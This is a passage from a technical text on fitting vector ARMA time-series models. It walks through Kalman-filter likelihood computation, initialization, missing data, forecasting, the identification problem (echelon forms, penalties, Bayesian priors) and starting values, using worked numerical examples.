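Suppose the series stood at 100 and 50 just before the first change, and the first change is w(1) = (1, 0). The filter predicted (0, 0), so the innovation is also (1, 0). Its covariance F(1) is the top left block of P(1|0):

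```
F(1) = |  1.29  -0.08 |      F(1)^-1 = | 0.779  0.054 |
       | -0.08   1.16 |                | 0.054  0.866 |
```

F(1) exceeds Σ because the first change contains both the new error ε(1) and a leftover from ε(0), an error that occurred before the sample began. The filter has to divide the surprise between them. It estimates ε(1) as F(1)^-1 v(1) = (0.779, 0.054), attributing only 78 per cent of the rise in series 1 to the new error. Multiplying this estimate by Θ gives the estimated carry-over, which is also the forecast of the next change:

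```
       | -0.5   0.2 | | 0.779 |     | -0.379 |
       |  0    -0.4 | | 0.054 |  =  | -0.021 |
```

In levels, the forecast is the last observation plus this change. Series 1 has risen to 101 and series 2 is still at 50, so the forecasts are 100.621 and 49.979.

The observation has also reduced the uncertainty about the carry-over. Its covariance was ΘΘ' beforehand and is ΘΘ' - Θ F(1)^-1 Θ' afterwards. Adding the covariance of the next error, I, gives

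```
F(2) = |  1.071  -0.021 |
       | -0.021   1.021 |
```

If the second change is w(2) = (0, 1), the series move to 101 and 51. The innovation, the observed change minus its forecast, is then (0.379, 1.021). The table shows how the two steps enter the log-likelihood.

| | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast change | (0, 0) | (-0.379, -0.021) |
| Observed change | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Innovation v(t) | (1, 0) | (0.379, 1.021) |
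| det F(t) | 1.490 | 1.094 |
| log det F(t) | 0.399 | 0.090 |
| v(t)' F(t)^-1 v(t) | 0.779 | 1.171 |
| Contribution to log L, with the 2π term | -2.427 | -2.468 |

The contributions sum to a log-likelihood of -4.895 for these parameter values. As a check, the covariance matrix of all four numbers in the sample has determinant 1.6301, which is 1.490 × 1.094. Setting Θ = 0, which makes the changes pure noise, gives a log-likelihood of -4.676 on the same data. With only two observations, the likelihood is therefore slightly higher without the moving-average terms, although an error of one unit in the estimate of Θ would matter a great deal in a longer sample.

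After the second update, the estimate of ε(2) is (0.373, 1.008) and the carry-over is (0.015, -0.403). The forecasts for the third time step are therefore 101 + 0.015 = 101.015 and 51 - 0.403 = 50.597. The forecast for series 1 stays close to 101 because the model subtracts half of that series' own error and adds a fifth of the error in series 2, and these two amounts nearly cancel.

### Starting when the level is unknown

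The simplest way to initialize the levels in the state is to give them a very large variance κ, so that the first observation overrides the arbitrary starting mean. By default, statsmodels uses κ = 10^6 for this kind of initialization. R sets κ to a million times the innovation variance (R Project, *ARIMA Modelling of Time Series*), but applies it only to the levels and starts the ARMA part from its stationary distribution.

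If κ is too small, the arbitrary mean affects the forecasts. Suppose the levels in the running example start with mean zero and variance κ, and the first levels are 100 and 50. The filter attributes a small share of each value's deviation from zero to the latest error, so the estimated carry-over is Θ(100, 50)'/κ = (-40, -20)/κ. With κ = 10^6, the distortion is at most 0.00004. With κ = 100, the next forecasts are 99.6 and 49.8, although a single pair of levels gives no information about the direction of the next change. R's documentation says not to reduce κ.

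If κ is too large, rounding errors become a problem. The update subtracts one number of size κ from another to leave a number near one, and double-precision numbers near 10^12 are about 0.0001 apart. DismalPy repeats a textbook warning against relying on the large-variance device in general use because of rounding errors. Rounding can also make a covariance matrix asymmetric or a variance negative, which some programs prevent with a "square-root" version of the filter. Klein, Mélard and colleagues (2004), in *A Program for Computing the Exact Fisher Information Matrix*, had this kind of problem when computing standard errors for VARMA models with recursions related to the filter's. Discrepancies in the fourteenth to sixteenth decimal place grew until the results were useless after a few dozen steps. They fixed this by averaging each matrix with its transpose.

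An exact diffuse start avoids choosing κ. It splits the starting covariance into a finite part and a part that κ multiplies:

P(1|0) = P* + κ P∞

The exact solution then lets κ go to infinity algebraically, before any numerical computation. *Exact initial kalman filtering and smoothing for nonstationary time series models* (1997) gives such a solution, and Koopman and Durbin (2003), in *Filtering and smoothing of state vector for diffuse state‐space models*, give exact recursions for several series. In the running example, P∞ has a one for each level and zeros elsewhere. In the limit, the first observation sets the levels to 100 and 50, leaves the carry-over at zero with covariance ΘΘ', and removes the infinite part of the covariance. The next innovation covariance is I + ΘΘ', the same F(1) as for the differenced data, and every later step also agrees.

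Bell and Hillmer (1987), in *Initializing the Kalman Filter for Nonstationary Time Series Models*, reach the same result with an ordinary filter. They use the first d observations to calculate the state at time d directly and start the filter there. With complete data, the likelihood is exactly that of the differenced series. The method needs extra algebra if any of the first d values are missing.

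The likelihood must leave out observations that serve only to locate the level. R drops those for which the Kalman gain is at least 10,000, which indicates that the large starting variance κ still dominates. In complete data, these are the same observations that would be lost to differencing. Keeping them would add a term in log κ to the likelihood, so it could not be compared with the likelihood of a model with a different number of diffuse levels.

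With cointegrated series, the starting state must be split more carefully into diffuse and stationary parts. The wholesale and retail prices in the earlier example share one nonstationary level, but the gap between them is stationary. A diffuse start for both prices would treat the first gap as uninformative, even though the model implies a known variance for it. Mélard and colleagues avoid this by differencing only the nonstationary combinations, which gives a stationary VARMA model, and starting the filter from that model's unconditional covariance.

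### What a rough start costs

Older and simpler programs often skip the starting distribution and set all errors before the sample to zero. The result is called the conditional likelihood because it treats those errors as known. In the running example, the conditional method treats the whole first change as a new error and forecasts the next change as (-0.5, 0), while the exact method forecasts (-0.379, -0.021). After two observations, the conditional log-likelihood is -4.801, compared with an exact value of -4.895, and the forecast for series 1 is 100.95, compared with 101.015 from the exact method.

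Such differences fade quickly when the model is well within the invertible region, but persist when a moving-average eigenvalue is near one. In a one-series model with θ1 = -0.5, a mistake in the assumed value of the pre-sample error shrinks to a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. With θ1 = -0.95, 36 per cent of it remains after 20 steps and 5 per cent after 60, the length of a five-year monthly sample. The exact filter allows for uncertainty about the pre-sample error by starting with a larger F(t), which gives the early innovations less weight.

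The choice of method mainly affects the estimates of the moving-average coefficients. Mélard and colleagues refitted published models by both methods. For 62 annual observations of mink and muskrat numbers, the exact method changed one moving-average coefficient from 0.91 to 1.25 in absolute value, while no coefficient on past observations changed by more than 0.15. For three US interest rates over 240 months, one moving-average coefficient switched sign, from 0.24 to -0.23 in their notation. Its standard error was 0.26, so neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, which weakens the switch as evidence. In a simulated series of 120 observations, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates.

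Real data cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, so the same paper also reports simulations of series of 50 and 100 observations from known models. It concludes that the exact method is better. The simulations started both optimisers at the true parameter values and kept only samples on which both converged, so they compare the two likelihoods under favourable conditions and do not measure how often either method fails in practice.

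Another approximate way to start the filter is to put a large variance on the whole state, but this discards information about the stationary components as well as the levels. Suppose the running example, on differenced data, starts with variance 10^6 for all four components. After the first observation, the carry-over is still almost completely unknown, and the forecast of the next change is (0, 0) with a variance of about a million. The second forecast error is therefore also meaningless, and the forecast for the third change is again (0, 0), whereas the exact filter gives (0.015, -0.403). As a result, the level forecast for series 2 is 51.0 instead of 50.6. The filter starts to behave at the third observation as the exact filter did from the first.

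The usual rule for how many early terms to omit from the likelihood can drop more than necessary. According to DismalPy, users must specify this number when the start is approximate, and they usually choose the number of state components. That would be four time steps here, although the large variances are gone after two. The loss is trivial in months of five-minute traffic readings but not in a decade of quarterly data. The statsmodels library lets users initialize blocks of the state separately, so a modeller can restrict the diffuse start to the levels.

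Bell and Hillmer show that the effect of the starting variance can last for years. Their example is a model that splits 176 monthly observations of US male employment into seasonal and nonseasonal parts. An earlier paper had started every state component with variance 10^12, which produced visibly different innovation variances from the exact start, especially in the first half of the series. Imposing the large variance one step earlier, before the first prediction, roughly halved the gap, so the result depended on what looks like an arbitrary programming detail. The effect probably lasted so long because the model has a seasonal moving-average coefficient of 0.88.

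### Missing observations

When a time step has no readings, the filter skips its update and the step adds nothing to the log-likelihood. When only some readings are missing, the filter deletes their rows from y(t) and C and completes the cycle with a smaller F(t). The available readings still contribute, and they also improve the estimates of the missing ones through the off-diagonal covariances.

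If, at the second step of the running example, the reading of 101 for series 1 arrives but the one for series 2 does not, F(2) reduces to the single number 1.071, the innovation is 0.379, and the step contributes -1.020 to the log-likelihood. The estimate of the missing level is 49.971, close to its forecast of 49.979, because the two innovations are almost uncorrelated. At the next step, the forecast variance for series 2 is 1.38, compared with 1.00 if its reading had arrived. The missing error has variance one, but 40 per cent of any error in series 2 reverses at the next step, so only 0.6² = 0.36 of that variance remains in the forecast.

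Other estimation methods handle missing values less well. R's likelihood method treats them exactly, but in its conditional method, which sums squared innovations without a filter, one missing value makes many later innovations missing. gretl's developers describe a differenced model with missing values as their most difficult case, because having levels in the state forces the program to use its slower, general-purpose filter.

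"Exactly" means that the likelihood is the correct density of the observed values. This is enough when the gaps are unrelated to the missing values. If road sensors fail more often in jams, the surviving readings overstate typical speeds, and the filter cannot detect this bias. Gaps also have to be coded as missing. SsfPack 2.0 expects -9999.99 for a missing value, so if an archive stores gaps as zeros, they would be treated as measured speeds of zero.

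### Convergence of the innovation covariance

In a model with constant matrices and complete data, F(t) usually settles down to a constant. The diagonal entries in the running example do so within a few steps:

| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(t), series 1 | 1.290 | 1.071 | 1.021 | 1.006 | 1.002 |
| F(t), series 2 | 1.160 | 1.021 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.000 |

The limit is Σ, the covariance of the errors. By then the filter has effectively recovered the past errors, so each innovation equals ε(t). The filter then reduces to the recursion ε(t) = w(t) - Θ ε(t-1), which the conditional method uses from the first step. This is why the exact and conditional methods agree in long samples of an invertible model.

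The speed at which F(t) converges depends on the square of the largest eigenvalue of Θ, which is 0.25 here. Klein and colleagues work through the start of another two-series moving average, whose errors have variances 4 and 2. The first innovation variances are 6.96 and 3.06, which are 74 and 53 per cent above the error variances. The larger eigenvalue of their coefficient matrix is about 0.93, so the excess eventually falls by only about 14 per cent per step. The decline is even slower on the boundary of invertibility. For a single series with θ1 = -1 and error variance one, F(t) = 1 + 1/t, which takes 100 steps to come within one per cent of its limit.

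Programs save computation by freezing F(t) and K(t) once they have nearly stopped changing, so that they only need to update the state estimate and the innovation. Mélard and colleagues keep this shortcut, which goes back to a 1980 algorithm for single series. The computed likelihood is then very close to the exact one. A missing value raises the uncertainty again, so the program must return to the full recursion after a gap.

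### Forecasts several steps ahead

To forecast beyond the sample, the filter repeats its prediction step without updates, as if all future observations were missing. Starting from the last time step T,

x(T+h|T) = A x(T+h-1|T)

P(T+h|T) = A P(T+h-1|T) A' + GΣG'

and the forecast of y(T+h) is C x(T+h|T) with error covariance C P(T+h|T) C'.

In the running example, the forecasts after two observations are 101.015 and 50.597 at every horizon, because the model expects no further changes once the carry-over has taken effect. Their uncertainty keeps growing. An error that occurs before the target date has by then had its full permanent effect, (I + Θ) ε. Each extra step therefore adds (I + Θ)(I + Θ)' to the covariance:

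```
h = 1:   |  1.021  -0.006 |     each further step adds   | 0.29  0.12 |
         | -0.006   1.003 |                              | 0.12  0.36 |
```

Twelve steps ahead, the forecast-error variances are 4.21 and 4.96. A 95 per cent interval for series 1 is 101.015 ± 1.96 × 2.05, or about 97.0 to 105.0. The forecast errors of the two series are almost uncorrelated at one step but have a correlation of 0.29 at twelve, because every error in series 2 has a lasting effect on series 1. Ignoring the covariance would understate the forecast-error variance of the sum of the two series, giving 9.17 instead of 11.80.

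These covariances treat the estimated parameters as known, so the forecast intervals are somewhat too narrow, and in small samples they can be much too narrow. Some software also leaves out the overall scale. For example, R's forecasting function for state-space models returns variances that the user must multiply by the estimated error variance.

### When the errors are not Gaussian

The Kalman filter uses only means and covariances. With the correct parameters, its forecasts have the smallest mean squared error of any linear forecasts, whatever the distribution of the errors. If the errors are not normal, a nonlinear forecast may do better, and the sum of log det F(t) and weighted squared innovations is no longer the true log density. Klein and colleagues call this sum a pseudo-likelihood and report that it still gives good estimators.

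Even when the errors are not Gaussian, the Gaussian likelihood is highest on average when the model's means and variances are correct. Suppose the innovations of a single series have variance one. A model that assumes variance F then has an expected penalty of log F + 1/F per time step, which is 1 at F = 1, 1.19 at F = 2 and 1.31 at F = 0.5. This calculation depends on the errors only through their variance. Wrong Φ or Θ coefficients increase the mean squared innovation and therefore the expected penalty. In a long sample, the parameters that maximise the Gaussian likelihood are therefore close to the true ones. Mélard and colleagues add that, under some regularity conditions, the estimators keep the large-sample properties they would have with Gaussian errors.

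The precision of estimated variances is an exception, because it depends on the tails of the error distribution. If the errors follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the sampling variance of an estimated error variance is four times what the Gaussian formula implies. Heavy tails also let a few extreme errors strongly influence the coefficients in any one sample, because the Gaussian likelihood squares the errors. A forecast interval of ±1.96 standard deviations also relies on the normal distribution. For traffic speeds that stay steady until they drop sharply, the interval can extend too far above the forecast and not far enough below it, even if the model's variance is right.

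### Origins

Rudolf Kálmán published the filter in 1960 as a way to estimate the state of a physical system from noisy measurements, and the Apollo spacecraft soon used it for navigation. Mélard and colleagues trace the idea of using it to compute a time-series likelihood to Fred Schweppe in 1965, and the innovations form to Rissanen and Barbosa in 1969. At first, statisticians who fitted vector models mostly used the conditional likelihood. Düker and colleagues note that Nicholls and Hall derived an exact likelihood for vector ARMA models in 1979 by a different method, reconstructing the pre-sample errors from the observed data.

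The filter became a practical way to fit ARMA models around 1980. Akaike in 1978 and Jones in 1980 showed how to start it from the stationary distribution, and Jones used it for series with missing values. Gardner, Harvey and Phillips published a ready-made algorithm for single series in 1980, which R and gretl adopted.

The vector versions followed within a few years. Solo (1984), in *The exact likelihood for a multivariate ARMA model*, presented several algorithms, including one for missing data, and described them as new applications of existing techniques. Shea (1987), in *Estimation Of Multivariate Time Series*, extended a fast single-series method to vector series with no missing data. The NAG library, a commercial collection of numerical routines, included an adaptation of Shea's method, which gave researchers a standard program for fitting vector ARMA models by exact likelihood.

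## When different parameters describe the same process

The Kalman filter can assign the same likelihood to different sets of coefficients. For some VARMA processes, two sets of Φ and Θ matrices imply the same innovations and the same F(t) for every possible dataset, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Econometricians call such a model unidentified. The remedy is to restrict the coefficients so that only one set describes each process.

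### A series of pure noise

Suppose series 2 is white noise, so that y2(t) = ε2(t), and series 1 follows

y1(t) = 0.7 y1(t-1) + φ12 y2(t-1) + ε1(t) + 0.1 ε1(t-1) + θ12 ε2(t-1)

Since y2(t-1) and ε2(t-1) are the same number, their terms add up to (φ12 + θ12) y2(t-1). An analyst can therefore estimate the sum φ12 + θ12 from the data, but not each coefficient separately. In *Large Bayesian VARMAs*, Chan, Eisenstat and Koop (2014) simulate this process with φ12 = 0.2, θ12 = 0 and error variances of 0.9 and 0.1. The table compares the exact likelihood of a sample with y(1) = (1, 0.5) and y(2) = (1, 0) under their values and three alternatives.

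| φ12 | θ12 | Sum | Forecast of y1(2) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.844 | -3.188 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.844 | -3.188 |
| 5 | -4.8 | 0.2 | 0.844 | -3.188 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.944 | -3.179 |

The first three rows would agree on any other sample too. Requiring stationarity and invertibility excludes none of them, not even the third, because Φ1 has eigenvalues 0.7 and 0 and Θ1 has eigenvalues 0.1 and 0, whatever the values of φ12 and θ12.

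### Common left factors

With the lag operator L, which shifts a series back by one step, a VARMA model is Φ(L) y(t) = Θ(L) ε(t), where Φ(L) = I - Φ1 L - ... and Θ(L) = I + Θ1 L + .... The general reason different parameters can describe the same process is that multiplying both sides from the left by the same invertible matrix polynomial C(L) leaves the process unchanged. If the products C(L)Φ(L) and C(L)Θ(L) still start with I and stay within the orders p and q, they give a second set of coefficients.

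With a single series, different parameters can describe the same process only when both orders are too high. For example, multiplying both sides of y(t) = ε(t) by 1 - 0.5L gives an ARMA(1,1) with φ1 = 0.5 and θ1 = -0.5, which is still white noise. Lowering the orders solves the problem. In a vector model, excessive orders leave more parameters undetermined. If an analyst fits a VARMA(2,2) to a VARMA(1,1) process, multiplying both sides of the true model by C(L) = I + C1 L gives valid coefficients for any sufficiently small matrix C1. With three series, C1 has nine entries, so the likelihood is flat in nine directions.

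With several series, the problem can remain at the lowest possible orders. In the noise example, take

```
C(L) = | 1  cL |
       | 0  1  |
```

Multiplying the model by C(L) adds c times the lagged second equation to the first. Since the second equation is y2(t) = ε2(t), φ12 falls by c and θ12 rises by c. The determinant of C(L) is one, so the determinants of Φ(L) and Θ(L) do not change. They have no common root, so checking for one would not detect the problem.

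Lagging an equation pushes its last coefficients one step further back, which normally raises p or q. The lagged equation fits within the existing orders only if some equation, or combination of equations, has no coefficients at the last lags. In the published version of their paper, Chan, Eisenstat and Koop (2016) therefore give a sufficient condition for the coefficients to be unique, which is that there are no cancelling factors and the matrix with Φp and Θq side by side has full row rank. The noise example fails this condition because the second row of that matrix is zero. Chan, Eisenstat and Koop add that most real processes probably fail it too, so imposing it on every model would often misspecify the process.

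### What happens to the estimates

Along the line φ12 + θ12 = 0.2, the likelihood forms a level ridge, and an optimiser stops wherever it happens to reach the top. The information matrix, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum, has a block for these two coefficients that is proportional to

```
| 1  1 |
| 1  1 |
```

Standard errors come from the inverse of this matrix, but its determinant is zero, so it has no inverse. A program that inverts a numerical approximation may still print standard errors, but they are meaningless.

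An analyst who does not know that series 2 is noise will also estimate its equation. Sampling error moves the estimated coefficients in that equation slightly away from zero, which gives the likelihood a weak maximum somewhere along the ridge. The estimates of φ12 and θ12 can therefore vary greatly between samples while their sum barely changes.

A process can also be identified in theory but nearly unidentified in practice. If series 2 follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.1, then y2(t-1) = 0.1 y2(t-2) + ε2(t-1), and its total effect on series 1 is

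(φ12 + θ12) ε2(t-1) + 0.1 φ12 y2(t-2)

The separate value of φ12 now matters, but only through a term a tenth as strong. The standard error of φ12 is about ten times that of the sum, so estimating it as precisely would take about a hundred times as many observations.

Forecasts can still be accurate despite this ambiguity because they depend only on the sum. Paulin and Elvira leave identification aside because their aim is forecasting and equivalent parameter sets give identical predictions. But the estimates still have to lie close to the ridge, and a small error affects forecasts more at some points along it than at others. White noise also satisfies the second equation with φ22 = 0.95 and θ22 = -0.95. If estimation error turns θ22 into -0.85, a shock of one unit raises the next forecast by 0.10 and the forecast ten steps after that by 0.06. If the estimates are instead φ22 = 0.1 and θ22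 = 0, the first effect is also 0.10, but it falls to 0.01 one step later.

A coefficient of φ12 = 0 does not by itself show that series 2 is no help in predicting series 1. The second row of the table has φ12 = 0 and gives the same forecasts as the first.

### The echelon form

The most common remedy is the echelon form, which sets coefficients to zero according to one integer per series, its Kronecker index. The indices depend on a list of the best linear forecasts, from data before time t, of y1(t), y2(t), ..., yN(t), y1(t+1), y2(t+1) and so on, in that order. The index k_i is the number of forecasts of series i that are not linear combinations of forecasts earlier in the list.

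In the noise example, the forecast of y1(t) varies with the past, the forecast of y2(t) is always zero, and the forecast of y1(t+1) is 0.7 times that of y1(t). The indices are therefore k1 = 1 and k2 = 0. Their sum is the smallest possible state dimension when the current error enters through the observation equation, so one state variable is enough here, compared with four in the companion layout.

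The echelon form allows coefficients on current values too:

Φ0 y(t) = Φ1 y(t-1) + ... + Φk y(t-k) + Φ0 ε(t) + Θ1 ε(t-1) + ... + Θk ε(t-k)

where k is the largest index. Dufour and Jouini (2013), in *Asymptotic distributions for quasi-efficient estimators in echelon VARMA models*, state the restrictions compactly. They amount to these rules for equation i:

- It has no lags beyond k_i. Up to that lag, all moving-average coefficients and all coefficients on the series' own past are free.
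- Of the coefficients on past values of another series j, only those at the last min(k_i, k_j) of these lags are free.
- Φ0 has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it. Below the diagonal, entry (i, j) is free only if k_j is larger than k_i.

In the noise example, min(1, 0) = 0, so φ12 must be zero and θ12 takes the whole 0.2.

For three series with indices 1, 1 and 0, the pattern is as follows, with an asterisk for each free coefficient:

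```
     | 1  0  0 |        | *  *  0 |        | *  *  * |
Φ0 = | 0  1  0 |   Φ1 = | *  *  0 |   Θ1 = | *  *  * |
     | *  *  1 |        | 0  0  0 |        | 0  0  0 |
```

The third equation sets a combination of the three current values equal to the same combination of the current errors, which are unpredictable. The forecast of series 3 is therefore a fixed combination of the other two forecasts. This model has 12 free coefficients, compared with 18 in an unrestricted VARMA(1,1). With indices 2, 1 and 0, it would have 17, compared with 36 in an unrestricted VARMA(2,2). Series 2 would then enter the first equation at lag 2 but not at lag 1.

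If all the indices are equal, Φ0 is the identity matrix and the echelon form is an ordinary VARMA model with no lag coefficients fixed at zero. Every VARMA process has an echelon form, and with the correct indices its free coefficients are unique. Dufour and Jouini note that the regressors for those coefficients then have a nonsingular covariance matrix, which removes the flat ridge.

### Choosing the indices from data

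The model is unidentified if an index is too high and misspecified if it is too low. Trying every combination up to a maximum index K means fitting (K+1)^N models for N series. That is 216 models for three series with K = 5 and about 244 million for twelve series with K = 4. With 207 road sensors, even K = 1 gives about 2 × 10^62 combinations.

An analyst can use tests to find the indices without fitting any of these models. Düker and colleagues describe a procedure by Ruey Tsay based on canonical correlations, which are correlations between linear combinations of two sets of variables. One set holds recent past values, and the other starts with y1(t) and grows by one future value at a time. After each addition, a chi-square test checks whether the smallest canonical correlation is zero. If it is, the forecast of the value just added can be computed from the forecasts of values already in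 the set. This determines the index of that value's series, and the analyst leaves the series' later values out of the set.

In the noise example, the first test should show that y1(t) is correlated with the past. The second test adds y2(t), which is uncorrelated with the past, so k2 = 0. The third adds y1(t+1), and the combination y1(t+1) - 0.7 y1(t) is also uncorrelated with the past, so k1 = 1 and the search ends.

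Other procedures, such as Donald Poskitt's 1992 method, use regressions. Poskitt's method estimates the errors from a long VAR, treats them as data in least-squares fits, and compares different indices with an information criterion, which penalises extra coefficients. It examines far fewer models than a full search but can stop at a local optimum. *Specification of echelon-form VARMA models* reviews such procedures and applies them to flour prices and German interest rates. Düker and colleagues warn that the available methods need large samples and heavy computation, and that Poskitt's procedure has been tested only on very few series.

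Enumerating the possible indices is still an option for small systems. *Bridging the Prediction Error Method and Subspace Identification* (2025), a control-engineering paper, suggests doing this when nothing is known about the indices in advance. It lists three possibilities for a system with two outputs and four state components: (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). With ten outputs and twenty state components, there are 92,378.

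### Scalar component models

In the echelon form, each equation has one maximum lag that applies to both past values and past errors. Scalar component models, which Tiao and Tsay introduced in 1989, allow the two maximum lags to differ. A scalar component of order (r, s) is a weighted sum of the current values of the series whose equation needs r lags of the data and s lags of the errors. The modeller looks for N linearly independent components with the lowest possible orders.

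Suppose three series have components of orders (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0). Put their weights in the rows of a matrix T, and write w(t) = T y(t) for the components and e(t) = T ε(t) for their errors. The model is then w(t) = A w(t-1) + e(t) + M e(t-1), with

```
    | 1  0  0 |       | *  *  * |       | *  *  0 |
T = | *  1  0 |   A = | *  *  * |   M = | 0  0  0 |
    | *  *  1 |       | 0  0  0 |       | 0  0  0 |
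```

Multiplying a component by a constant does not change its order, so one weight in each row of T can be set to one, as long as its true value is not zero. Adding a multiple of a lower-order component does not change the order either, which allows the zeros in T. The zeros in A and in the last two rows of M follow from the orders. The zero at the end of the first row of M removes the redundancy seen in the two-series example. The third component is noise, so w3(t-1) and e3(t-1) are equal, and only one of them can have a coefficient.

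This model has 11 free coefficients. The echelon form of the same process, with indices 1, 1 and 0, has 12 because it cannot impose the restriction that one combination of the series has no moving-average part. Chan and colleagues cite a proof that the two approaches share the same underlying structure. The data support the additional restrictions in scalar component models, but identification does not require them.

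Finding the components takes more work than finding Kronecker indices. For each pair of orders (r, s), starting with (0,0), Tiao and Tsay count the combinations of y(t), ..., y(t-r) that are uncorrelated with data more than s steps before t. A noise component appears once at (0,0) but twice at (1,1), as w(t) and as w(t-1), so they subtract the duplicates. Wilms and colleagues say the method is hard to automate because the user has to make judgements. The R package MTS includes search routines for both approaches.

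### Simpler forms

Another approach is to restrict one side of the equation so that only one set of parameters describes the process. The final equations form gives every series the same autoregressive coefficients and no lags of the other series. Any VARMA model can be put in this form by multiplying both sides by the adjugate of Φ(L), the matrix whose product with Φ(L) is the determinant of Φ(L) times the identity. For a three-series VARMA(1,1), this gives up to three shared autoregressive coefficients and 27 moving-average coefficients, for a total of 30 instead of 18. In the noise example, it also adds unnecessary lags to the equation for series 2, which becomes y2(t) = 0.7 y2(t-1) + ε2(t) - 0.7 ε2(t-1).

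Dufour and Pelletier simplify the moving-average side instead. In their diagonal form, each equation includes past errors from only its own series. In their final moving-average form, all series also share moving-average coefficients. Wilms and colleagues expect both forms to appeal to people who already use VARs, because they look like a VAR with a small addition. In the noise example, the diagonal form sets θ12 to zero, so φ12 is 0.2, which is the opposite of the result under the echelon form.

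### Choosing by penalty

Wilms and colleagues avoid the search for indices by choosing, among all the equivalent coefficient matrices, those with the smallest penalty. The penalty can be the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which tends to make many of them exactly zero. In one of their examples, a VARMA(1,1) of eight series with 80 nonzero coefficients describes the same process as one with only 32. They simulated 1,000 observations from the dense version, and their method returned estimates close to the sparse one.

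Reduced to two series, the two versions are

```
Dense:    Φ1 = | 0.2  0.05 |    Θ1 = | 0  -0.25 |
               | 0    0.1  |         | 0  -0.1  |

Sparse:   Φ1 = | 0.2  0    |    Θ1 = | 0  -0.2  |
               | 0    0    |         | 0   0    |
```

In the dense version, the terms 0.1 y2(t-1) and -0.1 ε2(t-1) cancel, which makes series 2 white noise. Its effect on series 1 is then 0.05 - 0.25 = -0.2, as in the sparse version. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 0.7 in the dense version and 0.4 in the sparse one.

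Minimising the sum of absolute values does not always give a unique solution. Splitting the -0.2 into φ12 = -0.1 and θ12 = -0.1 also gives a total of 0.4. Wilms and colleagues therefore add a tiny penalty on squared coefficients to make the solution unique. With equal weights on the two matrices, this penalty selects the even split, which is not the sparsest solution. If the absolute-value penalty is heavier on one matrix, the whole -0.2 goes to the other.

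For the first example, where the sum is 0.2, the methods therefore divide it differently:

| Method | φ12 | θ12 |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon form | 0 | 0.2 |
| Final equations form | 0 | 0.2 |
| Diagonal moving-average form | 0.2 | 0 |
| Absolute-value penalty with a tiny squared penalty, equal weights | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A forecaster needs only some member of the equivalent set, and the theory of Wilms and colleagues shows that this is much easier to find than one particular representation. The main condition for finding any member is that log N / T goes to zero, while finding a particular one requires N³ log N / √T to go to zero. With ten series, the second ratio falls to one only at about 5.3 million observations, although these are asymptotic rates and not sample-size requirements.

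### Choosing by prior

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. An unidentified model still has a posterior, but along the ridge its shape depends only on the prior, however large the sample. Suppose φ12 and θ12 have independent normal priors with mean zero and standard deviation one, and an infinite sample establishes that their sum is 0.2. Each then has a posterior mean of 0.1 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.71. *Estimation of Causal Invertible VARMA Models* (2014) proposes priors confined to stationary and invertible models, but this restriction excludes none of the ridge in this example.

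Other priors cover the choice of representation. In 1998, Li and Tsay treated the Kronecker indices as unknown parameters, but their applications used at most three series and took hours to compute. Chan and colleagues extend the idea to twelve series. They give all indices up to a maximum the same prior probability. Each remaining coefficient has a prior that either lets it vary freely or holds it at or near zero. Their simulation algorithm draws indices and coefficients together, so the results also reflect uncertainty about the indices.

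The 2014 version includes a test on the noise example, using ten simulated datasets of 100 observations each and starting from a deliberately oversized VARMA(4,4). In the exact version of the algorithm that sets unneeded coefficients to zero, the posterior means of the two indices averaged 1.29 and 0.48, against true values of 1 and 0. The second average implies that the correct value of zero had a posterior probability of at least 52 per cent on average, so the results favoured the correct value, but far from conclusively. In a twelve-series test, the estimates were nearly all close to the true values, except for two series that depended only weakly on their past. Chan and colleagues warn that their algorithm may not be able to handle 25 or more series.

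Recent work on larger systems mostly does not address the choice of representation. Paulin and Elvira use normal priors that pull the coefficients towards zero. These discourage extreme solutions such as 5 and -4.8 but are not designed to select a particular representation. *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* (2026) introduces a prior that can produce exact zeros while keeping the model stationary. It applies to pure VARs, whose coefficients are already unique, so the zeros are used to simplify the model and show which series influence one another.

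## Maximising the likelihood, its cost, and faster estimators

Once an analyst has chosen the orders and imposed any restrictions, estimating a VARMA model means finding the coefficients and error covariances that maximise the likelihood. No formula gives them directly, because each innovation depends on the moving-average coefficients through all the earlier innovations. A program therefore starts from rough values and improves them step by step, rerunning the Kalman filter for every set it tries. This is quick for two or three series, but for 207 road sensors it can take minutes or years, depending on how the program computes the likelihood and its gradient.

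### Starting values

Good starting values save time and can determine whether the search succeeds. Shea learned this from experience with the NAG library's routine, and found that the starting value of the error covariance matrix matters most. The usual way to get good values is to fit a long VAR, treat its residuals as the unobserved errors, and regress the data on past values and past residuals.

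Fulton's code for statsmodels chooses starting values by filling gaps in the data by interpolation, fitting a VAR(p) to get autoregressive coefficients, and fitting a VAR(q) to the residuals to get moving-average coefficients. A short VAR absorbs part of the moving-average effect, so in a long single series with φ1 = 0.5 and θ1 = 0.5, the search starts at about 0.71 and 0.22. If either set of starting coefficients violates stationarity or invertibility, the code replaces that set with zeros. NAG's *g13ddf (multi_varma_estimate)* lets users choose the starting values and suggests zeros if they are in doubt.

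### Keeping the model stationary and invertible

An unrestricted search can step outside the stationary region, where the filter has no stationary distribution to start from. Programs avoid this by searching over numbers that can take any value and converting them into coefficients inside that region before each run of the filter. For an AR(1), the conversion is φ1 = a/√(1 + a²), which lies between -1 and 1 for any real a. Setting a = 1 gives φ1 ≈ 0.71, and a = 10 gives φ1 ≈ 0.995.

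Craig Ansley and Robert Kohn published a version for vector models in 1986, which NAG and statsmodels both use. With one lag, it takes an arbitrary N × N matrix M, finds the lower-triangular matrix B for which BB' = I + MM', and forms R = B^-1 M. Multiplying by R shortens every vector, so the eigenvalues of R, which are also those of the final coefficient matrix, are below one in absolute value. For example, if M has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, but those of the coefficient matrix both have absolute value 0.78. With more lags, each lag has its own R, and a recursion combines them into Φ1 to Φp. The same method keeps the moving-average part invertible.

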